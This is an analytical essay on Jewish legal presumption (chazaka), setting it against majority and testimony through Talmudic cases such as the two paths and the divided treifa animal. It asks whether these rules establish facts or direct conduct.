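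Harush quotes Elchanan Wasserman, who illustrated the suggestion with the thrown divorce document. There is a doubt for the presumption to decide only if people know that the husband threw the document, so the word of one witness could matter only then. The example shows when a doubt exists, not that one witness could free the woman to remarry, since a change in marital status ordinarily requires two witnesses.

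Wasserman used Eger's suggestion to explain two rulings that had puzzled him. In one, a father who says that his son has turned thirteen is believed about ritual prohibitions, although the boy is presumed to be a minor. The Tosafists justified this by saying that the boy is bound to grow up, which makes his coming of age like something in the father's power. Wasserman asked why that should matter, since a living person is bound to die and people still presume that he is alive. He answered that because every boy grows up, people already wonder whether this one has, and the father only settles the question.

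The other ruling is that a menstruating woman is believed when she says she has immersed. Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century Italian rabbi, explained that the presumption that she is still impure is weaker because she can immerse whenever she likes. Wasserman took this to mean that her ability to immerse makes people wonder whether she has.

Shmuel Rozovsky, a twentieth-century talmudist, gave a different explanation. According to The Jewish Press (2012), he held that one witness fails because he has no power to change the status of anything, not because the presumption is stronger. When there is a doubt and no presumption, he changes nothing, so people believe him. Eger and Rozovsky would disagree about some cases in which a doubt already exists. Suppose someone has tampered with a jar of wine that everyone knew to be forbidden, and one witness says that the wine now in it is permitted. People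 might believe him on Eger's account, because they were already unsure, but they would not on Rozovsky's, because he is still changing the jar's status from forbidden to permitted.

Both explanations give reason not to infer from the witness's failure that a presumption is evidence about the present. Rozovsky holds that the witness lacks the authority to change a status, however truthful he is, while Eger holds that he has nothing to settle because nobody was in doubt. Falk ranked a presumption above a majority only when it was undisturbed. That ranking fits the idea that an undisturbed presumption is a kind of knowledge, but even the argument from persistence has some force in such cases.

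### Majority

The rule that a majority defeats a presumption has a source in the law of the red heifer, whose ashes purify people who have touched a corpse. The heifer must not be a treifa. Nobody can be certain that it was not, but the law treats the person as pure after the sprinkling because most cattle are sound. An essay by a later authority, on Sefaria, explains how the Tosafists infer the rule from this. The person was certainly impure before the sprinkling, so he was presumed to be impure still. If the majority were not stronger than that presumption, he would have remained impure, or his status would at least have been in doubt.

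Fuchs (2014) objects to the proof because people had already relied on the soundness of this heifer for other purposes, which may have given it the standing of a certainty. An ordinary majority that nobody had yet relied on might not defeat a presumption.

Many later authorities explain why majority outranks presumption by citing Wasserman's distinction that majority clarifies the facts, while presumption is a rule of conduct. As Zanger reports him, majority leaves no doubt for the presumption to decide, so the two never compete. Zanger adds an argument he had heard, based on the Talmud's wording. The Talmud calls majority "preferable" rather than "stronger", which suggests that the two have different functions.

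This explanation depends on majorities removing doubt, which the essay on Sefaria denies. It argues that anyone who follows a majority knows that there is a minority, so he cannot be certain, and that he ignores the remaining doubt because the Torah decrees that he should. Others have said something similar about presumptions. The essay supports its view of majorities with Rabbi Yochanan's remark that the rabbis followed a majority "in three places", where, according to Rashi and Maimonides, they treated the majority as a certainty. In those places they would therefore burn priestly food that had probably become impure, though it is forbidden to destroy such food if it is pure. The essay infers that people do not burn it on the strength of a majority elsewhere, because an ordinary majority does not make them certain.

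Another case shows more clearly when a majority defeats a presumption. An afterbirth is found in a house, and nobody knows whether it contained a dead foetus, which would make the house impure. Most afterbirths come with a foetus, so the house is impure despite its presumption of purity. Engelman contrasts this with the weasel's leaven, for which the householder must still search. In his account, the afterbirth is certainly in the house, and the majority is used only to interpret it. Nobody knows whether the weasel ate anything, so the majority would have to establish that the eating happened at all.

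He finds the same pattern in a ruling about a broken idol found in the street. Rabbi Yochanan held that Jews may benefit from an idol only if an idolater broke it to cancel its status. According to the Tosafists, this is probably how the idol was broken, but the fragments remain forbidden. Hillel Treivish explained that breakage alone does not cancel an idol's status, so the fragments do not show that a cancelling act took place.

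If majorities removed doubt in general, the cases of the leaven and the idol would be hard to explain, because the law treats the probable event as if it had not happened. Engelman allows that the estimates in these cases may be weaker than an ordinary majority, such as the majority of boys who grow up fertile, but adds that people generally follow such estimates in ritual matters even against a presumption of prohibition. The exceptions show that a high probability of change is not enough for a majority to defeat a presumption, though they do not refute Wasserman.

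One early view derives the ranking itself from a verse. According to The Jewish Press (2012), the Tosafists asked why the Talmud looks for a source in the Torah for following majorities, if the Torah already allows people to follow presumptions and a majority is better than a presumption. They answered with the opinion of Rabbeinu Chaim, who held that logic alone does not show majority to be better. As Fuchs explains it, presumption and majority are both legal tools, and without the Torah nobody would know which takes priority.

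If Rabbeinu Chaim is right, we can infer little from the ranking about what either rule is, because the Torah could rank two rules of conduct just as easily as it could rank a clarification above a rule of conduct. The usual explanation could still be true, but the ranking would not prove it.

In the lecture series *Doubt and Probability*, Avraham asks whether majority is a statistical rule. He retells a story in which a priest asks Jonathan Eybeschütz, an eighteenth-century rabbi, why Jews do not become Christians, given that the Torah tells them to follow the majority. Eybeschütz replies that he follows a majority when he is in doubt, and he has no doubt about this. Avraham observes that the reply makes sense if majority is a rule of conduct for people in doubt. If a majority were evidence, it would help determine whether Eybeschütz should be in doubt in the first place.

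Avraham also describes a case in which the two accounts of majority would lead to different rulings. Under the laws of purity, something that may be impure counts as pure if the doubt arises in a public place. Suppose that 80% of the food stores in a town are impure and someone finds a piece of food in the street. If the majority establishes the facts, the piece is impure and the leniency does not apply. If the majority only directs conduct, the doubt remains and the leniency may make the piece pure. Avraham gives this as an illustration and leaves the nature of majority for later discussion, since there are several kinds and some may be statistical while others are not.

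### A definite claim about money

Disputes about money seem to reverse the ranking. The Talmudic sage Samuel ruled that courts do not follow a majority in money matters. In his case, a man buys an ox that turns out to gore. The buyer says he bought it for ploughing, for which it is useless, and wants his money back. The seller says he sold it for slaughter. Most people buy oxen for ploughing, but the buyer still loses.

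Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Two to One Majority Verdict* explains the ruling by saying that an ordinary majority makes one answer likelier but leaves some doubt, and a claimant cannot take money from its holder while any doubt remains. Courts nevertheless order payment when two judges outvote a third. To explain this, the lesson cites Chaim Soloveitchik of Brisk, who held that a majority of judges cancels the dissenting opinion, so the verdict counts as unanimous. On this account, the ox buyer's majority is evidence but does not remove the doubt, whereas Wasserman thought majorities do.

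A presumption can succeed where the ox buyer's majority fails. In tractate Ketubot (12b), a husband discovers that his wife was not a virgin when they married. She says that a man raped her after the betrothal, in which case her husband would owe her the 200 *zuz* marriage settlement due to a virgin. He says that it happened before the betrothal and that he was misled. She knows when it happened and he does not, so her claim is definite and his is only possible. A physical presumption also favours her, since she was born a virgin and nobody has shown that this changed before the betrothal. Rabban Gamliel believed her. Rabbi Joshua disagreed, saying "we do not live by her mouth", but the law follows Rabban Gamliel.

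Falk first thought that the two rabbis disagreed about whether a physical presumption can win money. Harush reports that he rejected this because a majority is stronger than a presumption, and even a majority cannot win money. Falk then proposed that they disagreed about a presumption joined to a definite claim. But the ox buyer has a definite claim joined to a majority, and he loses. Falk replied that the buyer was at fault because he could have said at the time what he wanted the ox for. Harush objects that if this is why the buyer lost, his case proves nothing about majorities.

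In his notes on Ketubot, Shkop treated majority and presumption as different in kind. A majority, he wrote, is a clarification. Torah law requires courts to believe witnesses even though some people lie, and it likewise requires people to rely on a majority to establish that a thing is like most others. In money matters, that clarification is not enough, even when supported by a definite claim.

According to Shkop, a physical presumption only keeps the woman in her former position, entitled to a settlement of 200 *zuz*, and does not clarify what happened to her. Since she also makes a definite claim, the court is not taking money from its holder in the usual sense. Her right to the settlement is established, just as the husband's ownership of his money is, and his duty to pay follows from her right. If she had tried to prove from a majority that she had been a virgin, she would have failed,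 because that evidence is too weak for the purpose.

Harush had reached a similar explanation before he found Shkop's. He adds that when the ox buyer says he is sure he bought the animal for ploughing, he is only placing himself in the majority, where the court would have placed him anyway, so his claim adds nothing. A presumption gives no information about what happened, so the woman's claim does add something. A rabbi he discussed this with thought the explanation works only for majorities about what the claimant himself did or intended. With other kinds of majority, a definite claim might still help.

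Shkop's argument is the best evidence so far that a presumption is not a weaker form of majority. If both belonged on a single scale of evidence, the woman should not win where the buyer loses, because her support is weaker than his. But her success could also be explained if physical presumptions are clarifications, as Heller held on Zanger's reading, and stronger ones than a majority. A claimant could then win money on a physical presumption even though a majority would not be enough.

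The early authorities disagreed about how much the presumption can do by itself, so they do not settle the matter. According to Zanger, Ran allowed a physical presumption to win money only alongside a definite claim. Ri (Isaac of Dampierre, a leading Tosafist) thought it could win without one, and Rashi seems to have said different things in different places. Zanger finds that Ri's view could support either explanation. The presumption might win because it is as good as two witnesses, or because it does not clarify anything and so need not meet the courts' standard for proof.

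Wasserman used the second idea to explain a Tosafist gloss that applies Samuel's rule only to majorities drawn from general experience, such as what most buyers want. Under this gloss, a majority that people can count, such as nine shops out of ten, would be enough to win money. Wasserman's explanation is that such a majority is only a rule of conduct. This complicates the division in which every majority is a clarification and every presumption directs conduct, since some majorities would also direct conduct.

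Colon gave physical presumptions less power. In a passage that the essay on Sefaria quotes, he allowed the holder of the money to resist a claim based on one. He wrote that people presume a woman was still a virgin only because they should not assume a change earlier than they have to, and that the same reason supports leaving the money where it is. By contrast, he held that a claimant can win money with an assumption about behaviour, such as that nobody repays a loan before it is due, because if the assumption is true, the debtor is holding someone else's money.

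Colon's reason for the presumption fits Shkop's view well, since a reluctance to invent changes is not evidence about when the change took place. His conclusion fits less well, because Shkop gave the woman's former position enough weight to rival the husband's ownership. However, Colon does not mention a definite claim in that passage, and in Shkop's argument the definite claim decides between the two.

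### Two witnesses against two

Courts give two witnesses as much weight as a hundred. If two people say one thing and two say the opposite, adding witnesses to one side does not break the tie. Harush applies the same rule to majorities, so a majority that agrees with one pair adds nothing to its testimony. He argues that a presumption can still operate because it directs people's actions in cases of doubt and does not count as another witness for either side.

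Probability works differently. If nine cases out of ten go one way and two equally credible pairs of witnesses disagree about a particular case, their testimony cancels out, and the chance that the case went the usual way is still nine in ten. A court looking for the most likely answer would follow the majority and might well ignore the presumption. Harush's explanation makes sense if majority, like testimony, is a way of proving facts, as Shkop thought. Those who consider majority itself a rule of conduct have no obvious reason to exclude it when they admit a presumption.

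The Talmud applies a chazaka after testimony about a man's priestly status ends in a tie (Ketubot 26b). His father is known to be a priest, but a rumour spreads that his mother was a divorcee, whom a priest may not marry, and the court removes him from the priesthood. The court restores him when one witness says that he is a fit priest, then removes him again when two witnesses say that his mother was divorced. Another witness then supports him, which makes two against two. The rabbis in this passage agree that his two supporters count together although they came separately, and they disagree only about whether a court loses dignity by changing its mind so often.

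If the testimony is tied, he can be restored only on some other basis. Zanger reports that Rashi relied on the status that the first witness had established. The Tosafists set the two pairs of witnesses against each other and relied on his father's standing as a priest. Both explanations fit a rule that applies once the evidence has cancelled out. But the father's standing may not be an ordinary presumption of prior status. Ritva, a Spanish commentator of around 1300, explained that a fit priest presumably did not sin by marrying a divorcee. This is an estimate of how the father behaved, so it has some bearing on the facts.

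The early authorities also disagreed about how far a presumption settles a tie between two pairs of witnesses. In the passage on betrothal, Trani cited a Talmudic discussion in which two witnesses contradict two others about a woman's status, and a man who lives with her must bring the offering that the Torah prescribes for someone who may have sinned. Trani held that if two people say that she was betrothed to another man and two say that she was not, the accusing pair establish enough of a prohibition to require this offering. If the presumption that she was unmarried had settled the facts, the man would have nothing to atone for. Ri, however, classed the doubt left by two pairs of witnesses as only rabbinic. On his view, the presumption could settle the matter in Torah law, and the rabbis added a stricter rule in some cases and relaxed it in others.

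The clearest support for treating the presumption as a rule of conduct is a ruling by Zerachiah ha-Levi, a twelfth-century commentator known as the Ba'al ha-Ma'or. Three judges sit to certify a loan document. Two witnesses say that one of the judges is a robber, which would disqualify him, and two others say that he is fit. Zerachiah allowed the lender to collect because the judge is presumed fit, so he remains a judge and the certification stands.

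Zerachiah then compared this with a document whose two signatories have died. If two other people testify that the signatories were unfit to be witnesses, the Talmud does not let the lender collect, even though the signatories also had a presumption of fitness. Zerachiah explained that the court has to decide whether the living judge may go on judging and testifying. It has no such decision to make about the dead signatories, who will never testify again, and it cannot use their presumption merely to support a claim for money.

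Harush presents this as support for Shkop. If a presumption established a person's honesty as fact, it would do so for the dead as well as the living, and the lender could collect on both documents. The presumption works only for the judge because it governs how the court treats someone whose position is still in question. Yet once the court has kept the judge on the bench, it also certifies the document and takes the borrower's money, although nobody has established that the judge is honest.

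## Can two rulings based on presumptions contradict each other?

Zerachiah's court kept a judge on the bench without establishing that he was honest, though he may have been. A court can also use presumptions to give two rulings that cannot both be right. If Jewish law accepts such a pair, the rulings cannot both be findings of fact, because facts have to be consistent. A bath that was full at noon was full for everyone who immersed in it then. Instructions to different people don't have to be consistent in this way. A doctor who knows that one of two patients has an infection, but not which, may sensibly tell both to stay at home.

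If the law allows two rulings to contradict each other, that is good evidence that the rules behind them direct conduct. A ban on such contradictions is weaker evidence that the rules establish facts, since a court may have other reasons for not contradicting itself.

### The two paths

A man walks along one of two paths through a public place. One of the paths passes over a source of corpse impurity, but nobody knows which. Bankier's *Shnei Shvilin* explains that the man is pure because this is like any other doubt about impurity in a public place. All Daf's *Tohoros 5:1-2* records an early dispute about such a case, in which Rabbi Akiva ruled the man impure and the Sages ruled him pure.

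The Mishnah then adds a second man, who walks the other path (Taharot 5:5). Each man prepares food that has to stay pure. As *Mishnayos Taharos Perek 5 Mishnah 5* translates it, Rabbi Judah rules both pure if each asked about his own case separately, and both impure if they asked at the same time. Rabbi Yose rules them impure either way.

The Talmud narrows this dispute (Pesachim 10a, Ketubot 27a), and Sefaria's *Kessef Mishneh on Mishneh Torah, Other Sources of Defilement 19.2*, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century commentary on Maimonides' code, quotes its explanation. Everyone agrees that the men are pure if they ask one after the other and impure if they ask together. The two rabbis disagree only when one man asks for both. Rabbi Judah treated this as two separate questions, and Rabbi Yose treated it as if both men had asked together. YUTorah's *Two Paths* (2006), a short lesson on the Talmudic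 passage, instead attributes the leniency for separate askers to Rabbi Judah alone. Karo writes that the law follows Rabbi Yose, so if Rabbi Yose had rejected the leniency altogether, the law would not contain the contradiction.

Suppose the impurity is equally likely to be on either path. Each man then has a one-half chance of being pure, but they cannot both be pure, because one of them took the impure path. If the men had walked in different towns, each facing his own pair of paths, the chance that both were pure would be one in four, and a court that declared both pure might be right. With a single pair of paths, a court that declares both pure is certainly wrong about one of them if its ruling is a claim about what happened. YUTorah concludes that the rule for such doubts governs practice and does not determine reality.

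Harush compares the paths to the lesion that the priest found too small on his return, since on each day of the quarantine there is a real doubt whether the lesion had already shrunk. But it might have shrunk just before he returned, in which case everyone who entered the house that week did become impure. The rulings about those visitors could therefore all be true, though that is unlikely, whereas the two walkers cannot both be pure.

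### Asking together

When the two men arrive together, the odds are the same as before. If the court were reporting facts about them, it should not matter when they asked. According to YUTorah, the Tosafists therefore took the distinction to be only rabbinic. They thought that in Torah law both men would be pure even if they asked together. On this view, Torah law allows an open contradiction, which the rabbis restricted.

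The lesson also offers its own explanation, which is that two men who come together ask a different question from a man who comes alone. A man who comes alone asks whether he is pure, and under the rule for doubts in public places, the answer is the lenient one, that he is. Two men who come together ask which of them is impure. Any answer is lenient for one man and strict for the other, so there is no lenient answer for the rule to give.

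Both men used to be pure, and nobody has shown that either one's status changed, but it is certain that they are not both still pure. The presumption can therefore answer a question about either man, but not about the pair. This makes sense if a presumption is a rule for answering one question at a time. If it established that the first man had taken the pure path, it would follow that the second had taken the impure one, and a court could no longer declare the second man pure.

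The strict ruling for men who ask together cannot be true of both men either, because it makes both impure although one of them certainly took the pure path. The rabbis were evidently willing to give two strict rulings that could not both be true, and refused only to give two lenient ones in a single answer. They may have meant only that each man had to act as if he were impure, which would be another rule of conduct.

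In a related case, one man walks both paths. He takes the first path and prepares food, which people eat. He then completes the purification for corpse impurity, takes the second path, and prepares more food. Under *Mishnayos Taharos Perek 5 Mishnah 3*, the second batch is pure. If the first batch still exists, however, both are held in suspense, meaning people may neither eat nor burn them. Maimonides explains in *Mishneh Torah, Other Sources of Defilement 19* that one of the two batches is certainly impure.

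Whether anyone has eaten the first batch does not affect where the corpse lay, so the second batch has a one-half chance of being pure either way. But once the first batch is gone, the rabbis have to rule only on the second, and they can be lenient without issuing a conflicting ruling. Zerachiah used similar reasoning about the dead signatories, whose fitness no court would ever need to decide again.

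Avoiding contradiction doesn't explain everything in this Mishnah. If the man did not purify himself between the two walks, the second batch must be burned, because by then he has walked on both paths and is certainly impure. The first batch is still held in suspense. Yet the rabbis could have called the first batch pure and the second impure without contradicting themselves, since both rulings would be correct if the corpse lay on the second path. Perhaps the man's certain impurity removes the presumption of purity that might have supported his earlier food, but the Mishnah gives no reason.

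The pattern also appears outside the laws of purity. The Talmud says that only two of the four cups of wine drunk at the Passover meal require leaning to one side, but leaves it unclear which two. Leaning is a rabbinic duty, so a doubt about any one cup would normally lead to leniency. Someone who reasoned this way about all four cups would never lean, and would certainly be wrong about two of them. Ran discussed why people lean for all four, and YUTorah suggests that here too the question is which cups require leaning, so neither answer is the lenient one.

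Menachem Meiri, a Provençal commentator who died in the early fourteenth century, compared the case of the two paths to the last part of the afternoon. The rabbis disputed whether this period still belongs to the afternoon prayer or already belongs to the evening prayer. Yaakov Kanievsky, a twentieth-century talmudist, explained the comparison to mean that a person may use the period for the afternoon prayer on one day and the evening prayer on another, but may not say both prayers in it on the same day. Here one person acts on both answers, so the conflicting instructions need not go to different people.

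### Does the leniency come from presumption?

Both of these further examples rest on the leniency for rabbinic doubts. The case of the two paths may not depend on presumption either. The men walked in a public place, and in a private place both would have been impure, although both had been pure before. If a special rule about public places makes them pure, the case shows that the law accepts contradictory rulings, but not that it accepts them when they rest on presumptions.

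The private-place rule comes from the law of the *sotah*, a married woman who secluded herself with another man. She is forbidden to her husband although nobody knows whether she committed adultery, and such meetings take place in private. Yeshivat Har Etzion's Hebrew lesson on doubtful impurity describes a disagreement within Tosafot, the Tosafists' collected comments, over the basis of the leniency for public places. The Tosafists derive it from the sotah as well in tractates Chullin and Niddah. In tractate Sotah, they write that it rests entirely on the presumption of purity, so there is no separate rule that doubtful impurity in public is pure.

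Aryeh Leib Heller found another possible source in an argument by Abaye, which Harush quotes. Abaye argued that people must be more careful about danger than about prohibitions, since doubtful impurity in a public place is pure, but people may not drink water that may have been left uncovered, in case a snake has poisoned it. Heller objected that this comparison proves nothing if the leniency is a special decree. He concluded that Abaye thought the Torah permits doubtful things in general, and that the rabbis added strictness elsewhere but not in public places. Rava answered Abaye that the leniency does come from the sotah.

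On Heller's reading of either rabbi, the men's earlier purity is irrelevant. The best answer to the objection comes from the Tosafists' comment on the priest's lesion. They describe two people in a public place, one of whom has certainly become impure, and write that both are pure because of presumption. If a special rule had made them pure, the example would have been no use in a discussion of presumptions.

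It is less clear how this fits with the comments in Chullin and Niddah that rely on the sotah. The collection preserves the views of many scholars, who may have disagreed. Alternatively, the sotah's case may be needed to limit strictness to private places, with the presumption then deciding doubts in public ones.

Another explanation would remove the contradiction. In *Fixed Status in Half an Animal*, an exchange with readers on his website, Avraham mentions Elchanan Wasserman's view that wherever the Torah is lenient about a doubt, the leniency is a law of certainty. Wasserman's examples include doubtful impurity in a public place. This could mean that the Torah imposes no impurity on someone who may have had contact with a corpse in public. Both walkers would then really be pure in law, whichever path each had taken. That fits the Tosafists' view that the strictness towards men who ask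 together is only rabbinic.

### The divided animal

A later dispute raises the question of contradiction without involving public places. Avraham describes it from a collection of responsa by seventeenth-century European rabbis. A butcher slaughtered seven animals and then found that one of them had a perforated stomach, which made it a treifa. By then he had cut up the animals, their parts had become mixed, and he had sold half of one animal. The dispute was over whether anyone was permitted to eat the other half.

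A piece of meat that has left a mostly permitted group follows the majority and is permitted, like the meat found in the town with nine kosher shops. The law treats a piece still in its fixed place (*kavua*) as an even doubt, despite the majority. The sold half had left the group, while the other half was still there.

David ha-Levi Segal, a Polish authority known as the Taz, permitted both halves because the sold half counts as coming from the permitted majority, and one half of an animal cannot be a treifa if the other half is not. Other rabbis began with the half in the shop. They forbade it because it was in a fixed place, so they also had to forbid the sold half, even if nobody could find it any more.

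In *Pri Chadash*, Hezekiah da Silva quoted both opinions and rejected them. He permitted the half that had been sold and forbade the half that remained. Anyone who ruled differently, he wrote, "knows nothing of the laws of prohibition and permission". Avraham explains that da Silva could rule differently on the two halves because he took the underlying rules to direct conduct.

If the defect was equally likely to be in any of the seven animals, there is a 6/7 chance that the sold half and the remaining half are both permitted, and a 1/7 chance that both are forbidden. Since they come from the same animal, one can't be permitted and the other forbidden. Taken as statements of fact, Segal's ruling is probably true and the ruling that forbids both halves is probably false. Da Silva's is certainly false about one of the halves.

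Someone might object that majority is a kind of evidence, so rulings based on it should at least be consistent. Avraham replies that the rule for fixed places must still be a rule of conduct, because it treats a 6/7 chance as if it were one half. The objection has some force against da Silva, though, because the majority that supports permitting the sold half supports permitting the other half equally well. The halves differ only in where they were when the doubt arose.

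### Derived and parallel questions

Heller explained da Silva's ruling by distinguishing two ways legal questions can be related. A derived question is in doubt only because another question is, and answering that other question also answers the derived one. Parallel questions depend on the same unknown fact, but neither ruling causes the other.

His example of a derived question was an impure man who immerses in a mikveh that may be invalid. The mikveh is presumed valid and the man is presumed impure. If courts could always apply each presumption separately, they could declare the mikveh valid and the man still impure. As Avraham reports the argument, even da Silva would not do this. The man's purity is in doubt only because the mikveh may be invalid, so once the presumption about the mikveh resolves that doubt, the presumption that he is impure no longer applies.

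The two halves of the animal raise parallel questions. Both depend on whether the animal had the defect, but a rabbi's ruling that one half is forbidden does not make the other forbidden. A ruling on one half therefore does not remove the doubt about the other, and da Silva could apply a different rule to each. The two walkers' cases are also parallel, since both depend on where the corpse lay.

The distinction depends partly on how one describes the case. The amount of water decides both whether the bath is valid and whether the man is pure, so someone could call these questions parallel too. Heller could reply that under the law, the amount of water affects the man's purity only through the bath's validity, because immersion in a valid bath purifies him. No law makes one half of an animal forbidden because of a ruling about the other half.

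Another difficulty arises when a bath that was full at one measurement turns out to be too low at the next. Harush discusses the Talmud's ruling, at the beginning of tractate Niddah, that a man who immersed between the two measurements is still impure. The Talmud relies on two considerations together, that the man was presumed impure and that the bath is now known to be too low. If the answer about the man simply followed from the answer about the bath, his own earlier status should not count.

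A defender of the distinction could answer that the later measurement weakens the presumption about the bath, so that presumption can no longer remove the doubt about the man by itself, and his own status becomes relevant again. The Tosafists, whom Harush quotes, saw that this raises a problem for the case of the priest's lesion. The visitor to the quarantined house stays impure even though he was presumed pure and the lesion later turned out to be too small. It is not obvious why the presumption about the lesion survives when the presumption about the bath does not.

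The ruling on the bather does not match the probabilities either. Suppose again that the bath has a 1% chance of leaking below the minimum each day. If it was full at the start of the week and too low seven days later, a man who immersed at the end of the first day has only about a 15% chance of having used an invalid bath, yet the law treats him as impure.

Avraham argues that Heller's distinction would make little sense if Heller thought that presumptions establish facts. Both contradictions would then be impossible, since a permitted half and a forbidden half of one animal contradict each other as plainly as a valid bath and an impure bather do. The distinction makes more sense if a ruling can settle a doubt in law. Ruling on the bath then also settles the doubt about the bather, while ruling on one half of the animal leaves the doubt about the other half open.

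### Attempts at a single ruling

Heller himself permitted the whole animal instead of accepting the split ruling, relying on a Talmudic case about a mother and her daughter. According to Avraham, Shimon Shkop rejected that argument and thought that rulings on parallel questions may conflict. Shkop would therefore presumably agree with da Silva about the animal.

According to a reader's summary in *Fixed Status in Half an Animal* of an article by Yehoshua Enbal, Shkop held that the ruling concerns the animal as a whole and should follow its larger part. The whole animal is permitted if the butcher had sold more than half of it, and forbidden if he had sold less than half. If the two parts are equal, both remain in doubt, because the animal may count as having left the group or as still being in its fixed place.

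How much of an animal a butcher has sold does not affect whether it had a perforated stomach. The chance that the animal was sound is 6/7 whether he sold 60% of it or 40%. Shkop's method gives both parts the same ruling but gives no reason to think that the ruling matches the facts. A scholar can therefore insist on consistency and still regard his rule as a rule of conduct.

Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Chazon Ish, reached da Silva's result by different reasoning. He considered all three approaches tenable: the permission of the sold half could extend to the remaining half, the prohibition of the remaining half could extend to the sold half, or each half could keep its own ruling. The sold half is permitted under two of the three approaches, and the remaining half is forbidden under two. Karelitz followed the majority for each half, so he permitted the sold half and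 forbade the remaining one. Enbal explains this as a majority vote among equally weighted considerations.

The reader who summarised the article objected that this counts a single reason twice. The sold half is permitted because it left the group, and whether it also affects the other half seems irrelevant to its own status. Avraham answered that it matters because the sold half might be permitted in itself but become forbidden through its connection with the half in the shop. On his view, there are three possible answers to how the halves affect each other. Each of Karelitz's rulings has a majority behind it, but only one of the three answers gives his combination of a permitted half and a forbidden one, so the combination lacks a majority.

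Another participant thought the size of the pieces should make no difference. In his view, following a majority lets people treat the sold half as certainly permitted, while the rule for fixed places only leaves the other half in doubt. A doubt, he argued, should not overcome a certainty. Avraham was unsure that the rule for fixed places is only a rule of doubt, and noted that later authorities disagree about whether majority provides certainty.

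All these arguments about the animal concern majority and fixed location, not a presumption of prior status, so the case bears on presumption only by analogy. Avraham thinks the underlying dispute is about whether Jewish law may decide doubtful cases in contradictory ways, whichever rules it uses. The analogy is limited, though, because someone could consistently allow contradictions between presumptions and forbid them between majorities, on the ground that a majority is evidence and a presumption is not.

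### Why a court might refuse to contradict itself

Avraham gives two possible reasons for a ban on contradictory rulings. One is that such rulings look ridiculous and bring the court and the law into disrepute. The other is that a ruling should have at least some chance of being true, even if only one half, and two contradictory rulings have no chance of both being true.

The concern for reputation explains the case of the two paths well. Two men who come at different times each hear one sensible answer, but two men who come together would hear the court declare both pure when everyone present knows that one is not. The same concern explains why the rabbis could declare both men impure. That answer is just as certain to be false about one of them, but people can easily understand it as caution.

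The requirement of possible truth can also explain the case of the paths, if it applies to each answer separately rather than to all the court's answers together. Each man's separate ruling has a one-half chance of being true, but a joint ruling that both are pure cannot be true. It is harder to explain why the court may then declare both impure, unless that ruling is only a precaution and not a claim about what happened. In the case of the divided animal, the requirement would rule out da Silva's decision if a rabbi gave it as one answer about both halves, but it might allow the decision if the buyer and the butcher asked separately.

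Neither reason requires the court to believe its ruling. A court can care about its reputation without having an opinion about the paths, and a ruling can have a chance of being true without being likely. So Heller's insistence on one ruling for the whole animal does not show that he thought the rules reveal whether it had the defect. Avraham prefers to explain the view that a presumption settles a doubt in law by the requirement that a ruling be possibly true, because this requirement ties rulings to some possible state of the facts.

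Avraham also mentions a religious reason why people could rely on a presumption as though it were real clarification. If the law tells them to rely on it, God may ensure that they do not come to harm by doing so. If this protection extended to the buyer of the sold half, the animal would have been sound, and the other half would be permitted as well. But it could not make both walkers pure in fact, because one of them certainly took the impure path.

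The concern about contradiction may also help explain why Judah Rosanes and others refused to use presumptions when the facts are clear and only the law is in doubt. Avraham points out that the same legal question can come up again in a case with no presumption. The court would then decide it the other way, giving two answers to one question of law. He takes this as a sign that those who refuse presumptions here think a presumption elsewhere settles the doubt as a matter of law. He expects that two answers would not have troubled da Silva, who thought the rules were formal instructions. The case of the two paths weakens this explanation somewhat, since there the law accepts two answers to a single question of fact as long as nobody asks for them together.

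## May further conclusions be built on a presumption?

The dispute over contradictory rulings is also about whether someone who has answered one question by presumption may then treat the unknown fact behind that question as known and use it to answer the next.

### A mother and her daughter

The main case is in tractate Ketubot (13a–b). A woman has had relations with a man whom nobody else can identify. If he was someone she was forbidden to marry, such as a mamzer, she may no longer marry a priest. She says he was of good descent. Rabban Gamliel believed her and Rabbi Joshua did not, just as they disagreed over the bride who said she was raped after her betrothal.

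The Mishnah then repeats the dispute, this time about a pregnant woman. Aharon Popovtzer and Avraham Kanai, in *Chazaka mi-Guf le-Guf* ("presumption from one body to another"), set out how the rabbis of the Talmud explained the repetition. Ze'iri thought the woman in the first half had only been alone with the man. Rav Assi thought that in both halves she had had relations with him, so he took the second half to add that the daughter of the union is fit as well.

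Rabbi Yochanan held that whoever declares the mother fit to marry a priest declares the daughter fit as well. Rabbi Elazar held that even someone who declares the mother fit must declare the daughter unfit. Rabbah explained Rabbi Elazar's view by saying that the mother has a presumption of fitness because she was fit before she met the man, while the daughter has no such presumption because she was conceived through the act that is in doubt and so has no earlier status. The law follows Rabbi Yochanan, and both women are fit.

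Both women are fit or both are unfit, depending on whether the man was fit. Rabbi Elazar's two rulings therefore could not both be true as statements of fact, but they make sense as instructions to two people, only one of whom has a presumption. Rabbi Yochanan's rulings could both be true, but that alone does not show that he thought the mother's presumption revealed anything about the man.

At least one earlier tradition seems to have held that the law is stricter with the mother than with her daughter. *Lechem Shamayim on Mishnah Ketubot.1.9*, Jacob Emden's commentary, objects that this reverses the Talmud, where the mother has the stronger position according to Rabbi Elazar and the two are equal according to Rabbi Yochanan.

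### Does the case depend on a presumption?

Some early authorities explained Rabbi Yochanan's ruling without any presumption. According to *Ha-makhshir Ba, Makhshir Be-vita*, a lecture from Yeshivat Har Etzion, the Rosh (Asher ben Yechiel, d. 1327) thought the mother's definite claim was enough to permit the daughter. Meiri wrote in one passage that a woman needs a presumption only when she tries to take money from someone who holds it, and no money is at stake here. But elsewhere he attributed the ruling to her presumption.

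If the Rosh was right, the law accepts the mother's word about the man for both herself and her daughter. Rabbi Elazar could still treat the two differently because, as Kanievsky explained, one witness can settle whether something happened that makes the mother forbidden to a priest, but the daughter's descent requires two. On this reading, the only part of the passage that bears on what a presumption can support is Rabbah's comment about Rabbi Elazar.

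The mother's "presumption of fitness" may instead be an assumption about her conduct, that she is a decent woman who would not have had relations with a forbidden man. Avraham thinks Rashi understands it this way in his comment on the Mishnah. The presumption would then be an estimate of who the man was, and it would be unsurprising that it helps the daughter. But it would be hard to see why Rabbi Elazar refused to apply it to her, and Rabbah's remark that the daughter has no presumption would be a strange explanation for his refusal. Popovtzer and Kanai suggest that Rabbi Yochanan and Rabbi Elazar may have disagreed about this, with Rabbi Yochanan relying on an estimate of the mother's conduct and Rabbi Elazar on her earlier status. Avraham says most commentators understood the case as one of prior status.

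### Heller's argument from the unknown man

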